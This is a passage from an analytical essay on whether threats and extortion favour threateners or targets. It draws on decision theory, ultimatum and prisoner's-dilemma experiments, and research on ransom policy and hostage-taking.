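Predicting the other side can be a disadvantage for the same reason. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. If a subsidy makes the cost of simulation negative, the simulator always simulates. The other player then knows that she will adapt to his choice, so he is in the same position as someone who commits first. In one of the games, she gets 2 and he gets 1 if she can't simulate him. If she can, he switches to an option to which her best reply gives her 1 and him 2.

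In the game between Alice and Bob, the player who predicts the other's policy and adapts to it loses. If Alice adapts to Bob's policy, he does best to refuse, and she leaves him alone. If Bob adapts to hers, she does best to be unresponsive, and he pays. Baumann mentions a similar argument, that the worse predictor benefits because the better predictor can verify its commitments.

This isn't true of every game. Simulation benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can help both sides when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always chooses the best reply to what she learns and never carries out a threat that would hurt her. Their model therefore excludes an Alice who reads Bob's policy of refusal and threatens him anyway, which is the kind of threatener the symmetry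 objection is about.

### Whether it can be rational to carry out a failed threat

If Alice has no contract or machine to bind her, she has to rely on her own willingness to press the button after a refusal, when pressing it will cost her $500 and gain her nothing. Philosophers debated this problem during and after the Cold War, with nuclear retaliation as the main example.

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Frederick Kroon describes a view that became influential among strategists in the 1950s. They accepted that a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but thought that seriously threatening one could be entirely rational because the result would be so terrible.

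Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because leaks or spies would probably give it away, so it has to intend to retaliate. But it knows that if the threat failed, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. It therefore seems right for the nation to intend to retaliate but wrong to do so, which conflicts with widely accepted principles connecting the morality of an intention with the morality of the act. Alice faces the same puzzle about rationality, since it may be rational for her to intend to press the button but irrational to press it.

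As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if forming an intention serves an agent best, it is rational both to form the intention and to carry it out. Alice's threat is worth making if Bob is more than one third likely to pay, so on this view she could then rationally press the button if he refused. A threatener could defend punishing in much the same way that functional decision theory defends a target's refusal.

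David Lewis rejects this step in *Devil's Bargains*. He insists on judging the intention and the act separately, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the other. He accepts that retaliation can serve a purpose, for instance if the threatener has staked her reputation on it. But then, like Alice with her deposit, she has something to lose by backing down, and the paradox disappears.

Parfit (2001) tests Gauthier's view on the target of a threat in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and hopes to use them to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

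Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, because the disposition to ignore threats had been worth acquiring. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the man's life some time ago, and so made his life go better overall. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should then still die for the coconut, even if a rescue party had just landed on the beach.

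Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of the act. But he also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises, and a disposition to keep them can stop being useful once the other person has done their part. He would then have to allow people to break such promises whenever they could gain by doing so secretly.

Parfit accepts that a strange disposition can be useful. He adapts an example from Schelling, in which a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug was rational, but if the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the drug's usefulness doesn't make burning them rational. By the same reasoning, Alice could have a good reason to become someone who carries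 out threats but no good reason to press the button.

Parfit's argument applies equally to the target and the threatener. Both can benefit from being stubborn, and on his view both act irrationally when their stubbornness causes a disaster. The argument can't show which of them will become stubborn first.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier again argues that an agent shouldn't take all of its reasons directly from what would be best at each moment. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first would like help with his harvest, and can get it only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, returning the favour would take work and gain him nothing. If he knows that he will have sufficient reason to break his word, he can't give a sincere assurance, and both farmers harvest alone.

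According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1994 theory supports keeping such assurances but no longer supports carrying out threats. A farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, but if Alice presses the button, she is $500 worse off than if she had never threatened Bob.

Suppose agents carried out a plan only if it left them better off than having had no plan. They would keep useful promises but wouldn't punish refusals. This standard seems to break the symmetry in the target's favour, but it protects Bob only if Alice follows it too. If she is unresponsive and he refuses, he loses $10,000, whereas without his policy of refusal he would have paid $1,000, so by the same standard he should abandon the policy.

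### Whether the default favours the target

A defender of refusal can point out that Alice can always keep what she has by leaving Bob alone, while Bob can do nothing to secure his $10,000 against an unresponsive Alice. If she punishes him, she chooses to end up with less than she could have kept, whereas he was only trying to keep what he would have had without her threat. If both recognise the no-threat outcome as the default, it is also a natural equilibrium for them to settle on.

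But agents often disagree about the default. Even if Alice agrees with Bob about it, she gets $1,000 more from the other equilibrium, so her safe option lets her avoid the conflict but doesn't give her a reason to.

Baumann offers a better reason, which applies to agents that don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. A successful threat only moves money from one agent to another, while a failed one can destroy $10,500. An agent that expected to be in each position half the time would gain nothing on average from successful threats and would lose a lot whenever a target refused, so it would prefer a world without threats.

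He adds that an agent whose choices are correlated with those of similar agents may take its own decision to extort as a sign that others will extort it. An updateless agent might refrain even after learning that it is in the stronger position, because it would have agreed to refrain before it knew. This argument favors targets without appealing to a sense of justice. But it requires a strong enough correlation, and a threatener that isn't updateless can ignore it once sure that nobody can threaten it.

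### Who is watching

Punishing Bob may be worthwhile for Alice because of its effect on other people. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion with brinkmanship over the terms of a deal. In one case, Alice has twenty targets and could spend $500 punishing one who refuses, then collect $19,000 from the others. Armstrong suggests that an extorter might even want one target to resist, because punishing that target could make all the others comply.

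Brinkmanship works differently because people can usually choose whether to deal with a negotiator. If someone wrecks a trade agreement to prove he is serious, other potential partners will offer him fewer and worse deals. Since he gains little by following through, his target can credibly insist on fair terms. Armstrong admits that this resistance looks a lot like brinkmanship itself, because both sides threaten to stop the deal unless they get what they want.

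The effect of an audience on extortion depends on how many threateners and targets there are.

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| **One threatener** | Neither side has a best policy | Punishing one target keeps the others paying |
| **Many threateners** | Refusing one threatener discourages the others | Several different outcomes can be stable |

If many threateners face a single target, the target has the most to gain from being stubborn. A government that pays one group of hijackers encourages all the others, so refusing may be worthwhile even if it leads to great losses. In Armstrong's model, the hijackers have no other targets to impress, so they have no reason to carry out a threat that has failed. Baumann adds that if several threateners make demands at once, the target may be unable to satisfy them all, which makes refusing more attractive.

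When one threatener faces many targets, the threatener has the advantage instead. Bob's refusal can't protect him if Alice wants to make an example of somebody. The targets could recover some of the advantage by agreeing to retaliate together, because Alice would then risk much more for the same gain from each target. Without such an agreement, she can deal with them one at a time.

If there are many threateners and many targets, Armstrong thinks the result is hard to predict. Threateners and targets each want to show everyone on the other side that they are serious. A target may suffer or escape an attack for reasons unrelated to its own policy.

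### The cost of punishing people who never yield

Stubbornness also costs a threatener money whenever it meets a target who refuses. Suppose some threateners are responsive and some aren't, some targets pay and some refuse, and policies that earn less gradually become rarer. With Alice's payoffs, an unresponsive threatener loses $500 on every refuser, while a responsive one loses nothing. As long as some targets refuse, unresponsive threateners earn less than responsive ones, so their share falls. Once it drops below 10%, refusing costs targets less than paying, so refusal spreads until the threats stop.

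This is perhaps the best argument that the structure favours targets, because it doesn't require either side to commit before the other or reason about source code. It also explains why the two kinds of stubbornness differ, because refusers benefit whenever they meet a responsive threatener, while unresponsive threateners never do better than responsive ones against the same targets.

The same model shows how targets could lose. Suppose 30% of threateners are unresponsive at the start. Refusers then lose $3,000 on average and payers only $1,000, so refusers become rarer as well. If only one target in 100 refuses, an unresponsive threatener earns $985 per target and a responsive one earns $990, which creates very little pressure to change. If refusers die out before the share of unresponsive threateners falls below 10%, nothing pushes that share down further, and all targets keep paying.

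The $5 difference also assumes that responsive threateners can predict refusals for free. If it costs them more than $5 to find out whether someone will refuse, threatening everybody is the better policy, even though a few targets will refuse.

Mutual stubbornness also costs Bob much more than Alice. When he refuses an unresponsive Alice, he loses $9,000 more than if he had paid, while she ends up only $1,500 worse off. If both can adjust their policies after each encounter, she can hold out for longer. But if punishing him cost her, say, $20,000, she would lose more than he would, so a target who can raise that cost by retaliating has a better chance of outlasting a threatener.

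If prediction is free, however, targets can recover even after nearly everyone has started paying, provided there is a small but steady supply of people who refuse even though it costs them more. Unresponsive threateners would keep losing money on these people, and the proportion of threateners who are unresponsive would slowly fall towards 10%. After that, refusing would be worthwhile for everybody else. But the early refusers would need a reason other than saving money, because an agent that always chose the cheaper policy would pay at that stage.

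## What human emotions contribute

Anger, pride and a wish for revenge could make people refuse a threat even when giving in would leave them better off. An angry person doesn't need to work out how refusing will affect future threateners, and may refuse even if no one will ever threaten them again. Threateners who expect this have a reason to leave people alone, which they wouldn't have with an agent that gave in whenever doing so left it better off. This is the strongest case for thinking that resistance to blackmail depends on human psychology.

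### Anger as a commitment

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, use the sale of a house to illustrate an argument of Schelling's. A buyer makes a low offer, and the seller flies into a rage, demands the full price and storms out. A calm seller would rather lower the price than lose the sale, so a buyer who knows this can hold out. A seller who can't control their temper may give up the sale instead, so the buyer has a reason to offer more.

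The economist Robert Frank combined this argument with evolutionary biology in his book *Passions Within Reason*. He argued that natural selection shaped passions such as rage and love to work as commitments. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, developed a similar idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Guilt can make a promise believable because breaking it would feel bad, and anger can make a threat believable because the angry person may carry it out even at a loss.

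Anger works as a commitment only if people can't switch it off when acting on it would harm them. If they could, others would expect them to do so. But people don't have to know what anger is for. Reed and DeScioli point out that disgust protected people from infection long before anyone knew about microbes. Anger could similarly protect someone who has never thought about deterrence.

Others also have to notice the anger, which gives people a reason to fake it. *Emotions*, a chapter on behavioural economics, quotes Richard Nixon describing his "Madman Theory" for dealing with North Vietnam. This is Ellsberg's technique of appearing irrational, and it can work for someone who is calm. However, if everyone could fake anger convincingly, there would be no reason to believe it.

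Reed and DeScioli tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. They used an online ultimatum game with one dollar at stake. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder could send a demand and a short video. The responder was in fact an actress, who looked either angry or neutral. When she said she would accept no less than 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, probably because people already expect responders to reject offers below half.

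Anger therefore helped only when the demand wasn't believable without it. It also helped someone who demanded more than half the money and threatened to destroy it otherwise, which is closer to Alice's position than to Bob's. If anger can make either side stubborn, it doesn't explain why targets should win. The actress was also following a script, so the proposers were responding to a commitment that didn't exist.

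### How a taste for revenge changes the best reply

Schwarz thinks that a victim who cares only about avoiding ruin should pay a blackmailer $1, but he also describes another kind of victim who would refuse. In his example, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. Donald can pay her or expose her as a blackmailer, which would also reveal his secret. The table adds illustrative amounts.

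| What happens | Stormy | Donald without a taste for revenge | Donald if revenge is worth $9,500 to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blackmail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Donald refuses and exposes her | −$5,000 | −$10,000 | −$500 |

Without a taste for revenge, Donald pays, so Stormy gains by blackmailing him. A vengeful Donald prefers to expose her. If she knows this, she predicts by backward induction that he will, and leaves him alone. He is still a causal agent who picks the best option at each moment, and he doesn't have to imagine his decision procedure giving an impossible output. As Schwarz notes, causal agents "with a vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail.

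Donald refuses only if revenge is worth more to him than the difference between the harm and the demand, which is $9,000 here. If Stormy asks for only $400, even the vengeful Donald pays, because refusing would leave him at −$500. To refuse a demand for $1, he would have to value revenge at more than $9,999. Valuing revenge therefore protects him best against large demands, and a blackmailer who knows how much he values it can ask for just under $500.

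The taste for revenge can also hurt the person who has it. If Stormy threatens Donald without knowing that he has this taste, he refuses and suffers the full $10,000 of harm. By his own preferences this is better than paying, but someone who cared only about his money and reputation would call it a terrible choice.

Schwarz also considers whether evolution should have favoured agents that make "irrational" choices, since similar situations were probably common in our history. He replies that evolution could instead have changed what agents want, as his imagined engineer could. Any agent that acts on preferences could want to punish blackmailers, even without a human body or human feelings.

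On this reading, emotion is one way to carry out a policy that other agents could adopt through reasoning or design. Emotion may instead be the only thing that makes the policy believable. A threatener might expect an angry person to refuse, but a calm one to find a good argument for paying once the threat arrives.

We could distinguish these readings by comparing an angry target with a calm one whose refusal threateners can verify another way, such as by reading a contract or a program. If threateners leave both alone, anger is replaceable. If they threaten only the calm target, anger adds something that the other evidence doesn't. The closest case in Reed and DeScioli's experiment is the demand for 50%, where a calm face was enough.

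It would also help to know whether people still refuse when refusing can't affect the other side. People who refuse in order to punish would stop, while people too angry to consider the consequences would keep refusing.

### Why people reject low offers

Researchers can test this with the ultimatum game, because a responder who rejects an offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Responders often reject low offers, as seen in the acceptance rates for splitting $10.

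In a 2003 brain-imaging experiment, Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected low offers from other people more often than the same offers from a computer. *Money talks* reports a similar difference, with participants rejecting 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together. They rejected 56% of unfair offers when little money was at stake, but only 38% when the stakes were higher. We would expect this if people had a taste for punishment that they weighed against the money they would lose, as Donald does.

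The comparison with computers doesn't show why people reject low offers. They may be angrier with a person than with a machine, or they may see no point in punishing a machine that has no use for money. The impunity game separates these explanations because the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder rejects the offer.

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had 156 students play both games, with a random, anonymous partner in each of 48 rounds. Proposers could offer an even split or keep 80%, without knowing which game they were playing. They learned only their total earnings at the end, so responders couldn't build a reputation for being tough.

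Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, where they couldn't punish the proposer. Yet they reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game. Frowning, measured by sensors on some responders' faces, didn't predict rejection, but a separate test of how much people valued others' payoffs did. Prosocial responders rejected 46% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% for individualistic responders.

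Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers to punish the proposer, and that anger doesn't override their judgement. The difference between the two games is good evidence for this, but the evidence about emotions is weaker. Participants reported their anger only after all the rounds, and described it as fairly mild. The study also found only correlations between emotion and rejection.

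Other studies disagree about the impunity game. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also found that people rejected unfair offers more often when doing so cost the proposer money. But *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* cites work by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people rejected unfair offers even though the proposer lost nothing, perhaps because they didn't want to take part in an unfair exchange. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* argues that emotion alone can lead people to reject unfair offers.

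Even if Buskens and colleagues are right, their results don't refute the commitment argument, because a stable preference for punishing unfairness commits a person as effectively as a burst of anger does. Responders refused a third of the unfair offers, although refusing cost them money and couldn't bring any later benefit. An agent that cared only about its own earnings would have accepted them all.

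However, unfair offers still earned slightly more than even splits at this rate of refusal. A proposer who keeps 80% and is rejected a third of the time earns about 53% of the money on average. People's taste for punishment made unfair offers much less profitable, but responders would have had to reject more than 37.5% of them to deter a well-informed proposer.

### Press and Dyson's extortion strategies

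A low offer in the ultimatum game is easy to recognise, but in a repeated game one player can extort another without making an explicit demand. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, but when the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

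Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can guarantee that her surplus is a fixed multiple of the other's. A player's surplus is their average score above the 1 point each would get if both always defected. She only has to remember the last round and cooperate in the next with a probability that depends on what happened. The table shows a strategy that makes her surplus three times his.

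| Last round | Her chance of cooperating next | Change in her cooperation | Her surplus minus three times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| She cooperated, he defected | 0 | −1 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in her cooperation is always one thirteenth of the number in the last column. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because her cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so her surplus is three times his, whatever he does.

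If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and she averages about 3.73 points while he averages about 1.91. If he always defects, both average 1. A player who adjusts his strategy only to raise his own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, and she will earn more than the 3 points she would get from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson think that the extorted player can do better only if he has a theory of mind, meaning that he sees the extortioner as someone who might change her strategy in response to his. The game then becomes an ultimatum game. He can refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will settle for a smaller share. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, she is like an unresponsive threatener, and he only loses points by resisting.

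These strategies do less well in a population where players copy whatever is successful. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that two extortioners hold each other's surplus to zero, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads. Extortion does much better if extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless the players using them can recognise each other.

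### People playing against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people would give in to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told what kind of opponent they had. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used the strategy in the table. The other two were generous. They also rewarded cooperation, but never earned more than the human player on average.

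People would have earned the most by cooperating in every round against any of the four programs. But they cooperated only 34.2% of the time against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 playing against generous programs.

The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but less than the generous programs. The two extortionate programs averaged 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents a round, while the two generous ones averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Cooperating 10% less with the strongly extortionate program cost a player about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

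The programs couldn't learn from this punishment, so the players lost money without getting better treatment. The players may have refused because they resented the unfairness. But they didn't know they were facing a program, and resisting could have been a sensible way to influence a human opponent.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students and the strong versions of both kinds of program. They varied the number of rounds and whether people knew that their opponent was a computer. When people didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one, as Hilbe and colleagues had found, and this held even over 500 rounds. When people knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

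The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when people both knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Given time to learn, people gave up much of their resistance to a known machine, and their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

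This result fits two explanations. People may not resent a machine, or they may realise that punishing a machine won't change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy. If people gave in to that human too, their refusals to other humans would look like attempts to change the other player's behaviour. If they kept refusing, resentment would be the better explanation.

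Human extortioners don't always give way to resistance either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, even though cooperating would have earned them more. The extortioners still didn't become more cooperative. Without the bonus, the extortioners would have earned less than generous players, but the bonus made extortion profitable.

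*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found that extortion could also be profitable when one player had more power than the others. In one version of the game, powerful players who extorted earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't. Human resistance therefore limits extortion in some games but not in others, depending partly on the payoffs.

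### Resistance without anger

A program can resist extortion too. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, study fixed strategies they call "unbending". An extortioner playing against one of these earns less the larger the share she tries to take. If she adjusts her strategy to earn as much as possible, she ends up playing fairly. The unbending player has no feelings and doesn't need to recognise extortion.

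The generous strategies that Hilbe and colleagues used are of this kind. When the strongly generous program plays against the extortioner from the table, the extortioner averages 2.5 points and the program 1.5. If she stops trying to take a larger surplus than the program, both average 3, so she has a reason to become fair.

Full cooperation would have earned the program about 1.91 points a round against the same extortioner, so it loses about 0.41 points a round until she adapts, if she ever does. Resistance by a calm program, like resistance by an angry person, therefore works only against an extortioner who responds to incentives.

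*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends this to a population of players arranged on a grid. Without unbending players, extortioners could make up half of the population, with the other half always cooperating. Unbending players kept extortioners from dominating, however large a share the extortioners demanded.

These models support the view that an agent can carry out a policy of refusal without emotion. They provide less evidence about whether it can convince others of that policy beforehand without emotion, because an adaptive extortioner learns from her scores and doesn't need to believe anything about the other player. People who face a single threat don't get 500 rounds to demonstrate their policy, so a visible temper may still be useful to them. An agent with readable source code could show its policy that way instead,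 if the threatener could understand the code and trusted that it was the code actually running.

### Fear and sympathy

Other emotions, such as dread, make people easier to blackmail. If dread makes losing his savings feel twice as bad, Bob's critical risk falls from 10% to 5%. It rises to 20% if pride makes paying feel twice as bad. A threatener therefore gains by frightening Bob without hurting his pride.

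Fear can also make people give in to a threat that the agents in the simple threat game would ignore. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none. An agent without fear would be immune to this kind of pressure, so human psychology can make extortion easier as well as harder.

Sympathy can weaken resistance when the harm would fall on somebody else. Reed and DeScioli suggest that sad and frightened faces may make claims of hardship and danger more credible, much as angry faces do for threats. A kidnapper can make the danger seem real by sending a family a video of the hostage crying, even if the kidnapper's own words wouldn't convince them.

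People also tend to care more about one identified victim than about a larger number known only as a statistic. This works against a policy of refusal, which may sacrifice a known hostage to protect people nobody can yet identify. Suppose paying a ransom would save one hostage but lead, on average, to two later deaths. Someone who counted all lives equally would refuse, but someone who gave the known hostage more than twice the weight of an unknown future victim would pay. A government official could sincerely support a rule against ransoms and still break it after meeting the hostage's parents.

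## Evidence from hostage-taking and terrorism

A government may break its own rule against concessions even if it feels no sympathy for a hostage's parents, because refusing can turn out worse than it expected when it made the rule. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a simple game to examine when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Governments that have promised never to give in sometimes do, and terrorists still take hostages, although the usual argument for such a promise is that terrorists who expect to get nothing have no reason to take them.

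### Why a government breaks its pledge

*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the order of moves in the 1988 model. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, and higher spending makes an attempt to take hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either meets their demands or refuses.

When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know how much harm a refusal will do, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. Suppose the government counts conceding as 30 units of harm in every incident. Refusing does 10 units of harm in four incidents out of five and 100 in the fifth, in which the hostages are schoolchildren. Refusing every time does 28 units of harm on average, slightly less than conceding every time, so a government choosing between these two rules would sincerely pledge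 to refuse. But once terrorists have seized a school, keeping the pledge does 70 more units of harm than breaking it.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments known for refusing to negotiate. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in May 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986.

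If the government in the example decided case by case, it would lose 14 per incident, half as much as if it always refused. Always refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than half of the incidents.

The terrorists attack if they expect to gain on average. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to them, a refusal −1 and a failed attempt −2. The table shows their average payoff from an attempt, first with these numbers and then if they also value publicity.

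| What the terrorists expect | If half of attempts fail | If one attempt in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| The government always refuses | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| The government concedes one time in five | −0.4 | +0.56 |
| It always refuses, but publicity makes a refusal worth +1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| It always refuses, and even a failed attempt is worth +1 | +1 | +1 |

Where protection is weak, conceding only for schoolchildren is enough to make hostage-taking worthwhile, because terrorists who can choose to attack a school can expect a concession every time. In the last two rows, the terrorists know that the government will never concede, but they may attack anyway. Better protection stops those who want publicity from a successful hostage-taking, but not those who would welcome martyrdom in a failed one.

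According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge never to negotiate works in the 1988 model only if the terrorists believe it, neither side is uncertain about the payoffs, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to prevent successful attacks. In the master's thesis *Calculating Terror*, Laster (2013) calls all four assumptions unrealistic.

Reputation can make the pledge easier to keep. If giving in over the schoolchildren would lead to future attacks with a further loss of 80, the total loss from conceding would be 110, and the government would do better to refuse. If the loss from future attacks would be only 50, it would still concede. Laster notes that Lapan and Sandler suggest a reputation for refusing may be worthwhile over repeated incidents, but they don't analyse this in detail. Sandler and Arce think it would take something like a constitutional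 amendment to stop a government from breaking its pledge, or a heavy punishment for conceding, which would work like Alice's deposit.

Without such a constraint, terrorists have to guess what the government will do. In models that Sandler and two colleagues published in 1983, terrorists base this guess on past concessions, so a concession made for exceptional hostages can encourage people who hold ordinary ones. When the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon, the kidnappers released some hostages but took others, which gave them more to trade.

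Nax (2008), in *Modeling Hostage-Taking*, also models reputation, and Laster extends the model to two rounds. In Laster's version, a "kidnapper" takes hostages only if he expects the government to bargain, while a "killer" always takes them and kills them even if the government gives in. The killer differs from an unresponsive Alice, who leaves Bob alone once he has paid. A government may want to pay kidnappers and refuse killers, since paying a killer saves no one, but it can't always tell which it is facing.

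### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

In 2012, David Cohen, a senior official at the US Treasury, claimed that kidnappers preferred not to take Americans or Britons because they knew they wouldn't receive a ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this claim in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, using political kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the rest of the European Union; and countries whose governments reportedly make concessions, such as France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

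Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events with an average rate, and estimates when that rate changed and how much it rose after kidnappers won concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

Sandler gave a simpler summary in a university press release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016). He said that kidnappers take approximately one more hostage each time a government gets one back by giving in.

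Earlier work also links concessions to more kidnappings. Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage taking* (2009) found that past concessions had a stronger effect on later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. Mullen (2015), in *Terrorist Kidnappings for Ransom*, cites an estimate that each successful negotiation leads to 2.62 more kidnappings. That is far above Sandler's "approximately one", which suggests that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

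Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the early 1970s, examines the 2016 study in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a review for RAND, an American research institute. He reports how often kidnappers won concessions in each group.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
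| European Union except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries that reportedly concede | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The policies differ less in practice than their names suggest. Even for hostages from countries that reportedly concede, kidnappers won a known concession in fewer than a quarter of cases. Before 2001, they won concessions more often for American hostages than for those of any other nationality in the table. Jenkins suggests that the American figure may include concessions by other governments as well as the secret US arms sales to Iran.

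According to the study, concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the conceding countries after 2008. Eight of the ten conceding countries are also in the European Union group, so the two results aren't independent. Jenkins also points to anecdotal evidence that al-Qaeda was then kidnapping people in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. If al-Qaeda was expanding there, kidnappings and ransoms would both have increased even if ransoms had no effect on later kidnappings.

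The study also concludes that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase in the median rate by refusing concessions. This figure is an estimate of what would have happened if they had conceded more often, so its accuracy depends on whether the model separated the effect of concessions from the effects of other changes.

### Whether refusal protects a country's citizens from capture

Americans are kidnapped more often than citizens of other Western countries. Jenkins uses the Global Terrorism Database, kept at the University of Maryland, which lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, therefore have the highest counts.

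In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), the think tank New America used a different database, covering 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

These totals don't measure how much danger an individual traveller faced. There are many more Americans than French people, and the two groups don't travel to the same places in the same numbers. A fair comparison would divide the number of kidnappings by the number of citizens working or travelling where kidnappers operate. France and Britain have similar populations and almost equal totals, but Jenkins notes that there may be more French than British citizens in North Africa, for example.

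Changes over time aren't much clearer. The database records 66 kidnappings of Americans in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, though the official US policy, adopted in 1973, stayed the same throughout. Other causes must have had a large effect on the numbers, probably including wars and changes in which groups were active.

The small number of kidnappings also makes a policy's effect hard to measure. Kidnappers took about eight Americans a year on average. Even if that rate never changed, the yearly total would vary by chance from about three to 14 in most years. A policy that prevented two kidnappings a year could be well worth having, but nobody could detect its effect by comparing one year with the next.

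Jenkins concludes there is little historical evidence that the American policy reduces kidnappings, but this isn't evidence that the policy has no effect. The raw totals are compatible with the policy making no difference, and also with Sandler's view that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does and that concessions would make matters worse.

### What happens to people already held

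The evidence that refusal endangers hostages is stronger. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of the hostages they took from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

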